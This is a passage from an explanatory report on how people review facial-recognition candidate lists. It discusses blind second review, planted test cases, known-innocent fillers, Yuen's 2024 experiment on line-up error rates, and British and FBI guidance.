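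The British procedure involves two people but does not blind the second. According to the UK government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, the investigating officer receives only a match that the operator has already confirmed. The officer therefore knows which face the operator picked, and usually a good deal about the case. This knowledge helps in testing an alibi but may distort a comparison of two faces.

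### Planting known matches in live work

Agencies seldom find out how often their reviewers are wrong. One remedy is to mix test cases with known answers into the ordinary workload. CSAFE reports that the Houston Forensic Science Center did this with fingerprints, using 376 prints in 144 blind test cases over two years. Examiners had to decide whether each print was good enough to search, run the search and judge the results, as in real casework.

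A passport office could store an old photograph of a volunteer in its database and then submit a new one in a fictitious application under another name. The office would record a miss if the software listed the old photograph and the reviewer answered "not here". If the photograph wasn't listed, the office would learn about the software's performance instead of the reviewer's. Staff would need to withdraw the file before anyone printed a passport or opened an investigation.

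Planting one match a day would add under 2 per cent to a reviewer's daily workload of 60 lists. After a year of about 220 working days, the office would know each reviewer's hit rate to within about seven percentage points. Nearly all the office's real applicants are honest, so the share of ordinary lists from which a reviewer picks someone is already close to that reviewer's false alarm rate, and the office wouldn't need to plant match-absent lists. Police don't know how many of the people they search for are in the database, so they would have to plant lists both with and without a match.

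Planting cases doesn't prevent errors directly. But if reviewers learn the answer after each test, they get the feedback that the job otherwise lacks.

### Adding faces known to be innocent

Every face on an ordinary candidate list belongs to someone police could investigate. If the reviewer picks the wrong person, that person becomes a suspect, and nothing about the selection shows that it is wrong. Stewart and Kukucka quote a description of this arrangement as "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer".

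A properly run eyewitness line-up avoids the problem by placing one suspect among fillers, people whom police already know to be innocent. If a witness picks a filler, police know the choice is wrong and don't arrest that person. Fillers therefore reveal mistakes and reduce the chance that a witness wrongly picks an innocent suspect.

Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime to candidate lists, such as people who resemble the person in the probe image but died before the crime. The software could search a separate collection of these people's photographs and mix the closest matches with the real candidates, without telling the reviewer which were which.

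Suppose each list has six real candidates and six fillers, and reviewers pick 400 faces from 1,000 lists. If 100 of those picks are fillers, and each filler is as likely to be picked as each innocent candidate, then roughly another 100 picks are innocent candidates. About 200 of the 300 people who came under suspicion would be the right people. The agency could estimate its error rate in real searches this way without waiting for investigators to resolve every case.

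Fillers also make the list longer, which conflicts with the advice to keep lists short. If a reviewer has a 9 per cent chance of accepting any one stranger, which fits the passport reviewers' false alarm rate, a list of six strangers produces a false alarm 43 per cent of the time. With six fillers added, the reviewer picks someone 68 per cent of the time, but half of those picks are fillers, so a real candidate comes under suspicion on only 34 per cent of lists. The reviewer also finds fewer true matches, with the hit rate falling from about 53 to 47 per cent in the signal detection model.

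In a 2024 experiment with 541 students, Yuen tested the use of fillers in face comparison. Each student compared 14 stills from staged crime videos with a single police-style photograph, and another 14 with a line-up of six. The photograph or line-up included the culprit in half of the comparisons of each type. The stills were slightly blurred, and students had no time limit.

Students identified the culprit in 83 per cent of single comparisons but only 65 per cent of line-ups. When the culprit was absent, they wrongly accepted 20 per cent of the single photographs and picked somebody from 59 per cent of the line-ups. How much harm those picks would do depends on how many of the six people are suspects. Yuen didn't designate an innocent suspect, and instead estimated the risk under different assumptions:

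| What the student saw | Innocent suspect picked when the culprit was absent | Share of suspect identifications that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One suspect alone | 20% | 82% |
| Six faces, all of them suspects | 59% | 54% |
| One suspect among fillers, only some of them plausible | 23% | 74% |
| One suspect among five equally plausible fillers | 10% | 85% |

An ordinary candidate list resembles the case in the second row, where nearly half of the identifications were wrong. Even among identifications that students made with at least 90 per cent confidence, 29 per cent would have been wrong if all six people had been suspects.

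Fillers show a benefit only in the last row, and Yuen's line-ups did not meet that row's condition. Research assistants had chosen fillers who fitted the culprit's description and looked generally similar, but students picked some faces more often than others, as if only about three of the six were plausible. On that basis, an innocent suspect was slightly worse off in the line-up than if shown alone.

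These percentages also assume that half of the suspects are guilty. Yuen's error rates imply that if only one in ten were guilty, about 32 per cent of identifications from single photographs would be correct, compared with 42 per cent from perfectly fair line-ups and 24 per cent from line-ups like the ones in the experiment. The quality of the fillers makes a bigger difference when most suspects are innocent.

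Good lineup fillers are hard to find after a face search because software picked the suspect from a huge database for resembling the culprit. A filler chosen by eye will usually resemble the culprit less, so the suspect stands out. Yuen mentions a proposal to run the same probe image through another region's database and use the people it returns as fillers. If the databases are of similar size, these people should resemble the culprit about as much as the suspect does, but police would have to be sure that none of them had been near the crime.

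Yuen suggests using such line-ups when a second examiner checks the first identification. The second examiner would see the suspect among fillers without knowing whom the first had picked. Choosing a filler would cast doubt on the identification, and doing so often in real cases would show that an examiner was unreliable.

Yuen also asked students to rate how sure they were that each face they had not picked was someone else. When they confidently rejected a whole line-up, they were right 78 per cent of the time, but confident ratings of individual faces were right 86 per cent of the time. Reviewers of candidate lists could give the same ratings, although this would take time unless the list was short.

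Fingerprint evidence is consistent with this. Yuen cites an experiment by Quigley-McBride and Wells in which fillers reduced false matches to suspects and slightly reduced correct matches. People were no better at recognising that a print didn't match. False matches to suspects fell because some wrong picks landed on fillers instead.

### What official guidance requires

British guidance deals mainly with what happens after the search. The Home Office's *Summary* states that results "are not evidential and are treated as intelligence". Users and investigators must examine the candidates by eye and look for other evidence before acting. After NPL's findings, police reissued this guidance and the related training. The *Summary* contains no rule on whether operators should see the scores or on the order in which the faces should appear.

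Guidance for specialists is more demanding. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which the FBI set up in 2009, recommends that a second examiner repeat each comparison without knowing the first examiner's opinion, as Yuen explains. This recommendation applies to detailed comparisons of two faces, not to the quick review that determines which candidate reaches the examiner.

British inspectors have called for stronger national standards, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises a law on police use of face recognition and an independent body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. That body would need police forces to keep candidate lists and reviewers' answers in order to enforce any rule on how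 people review the lists.
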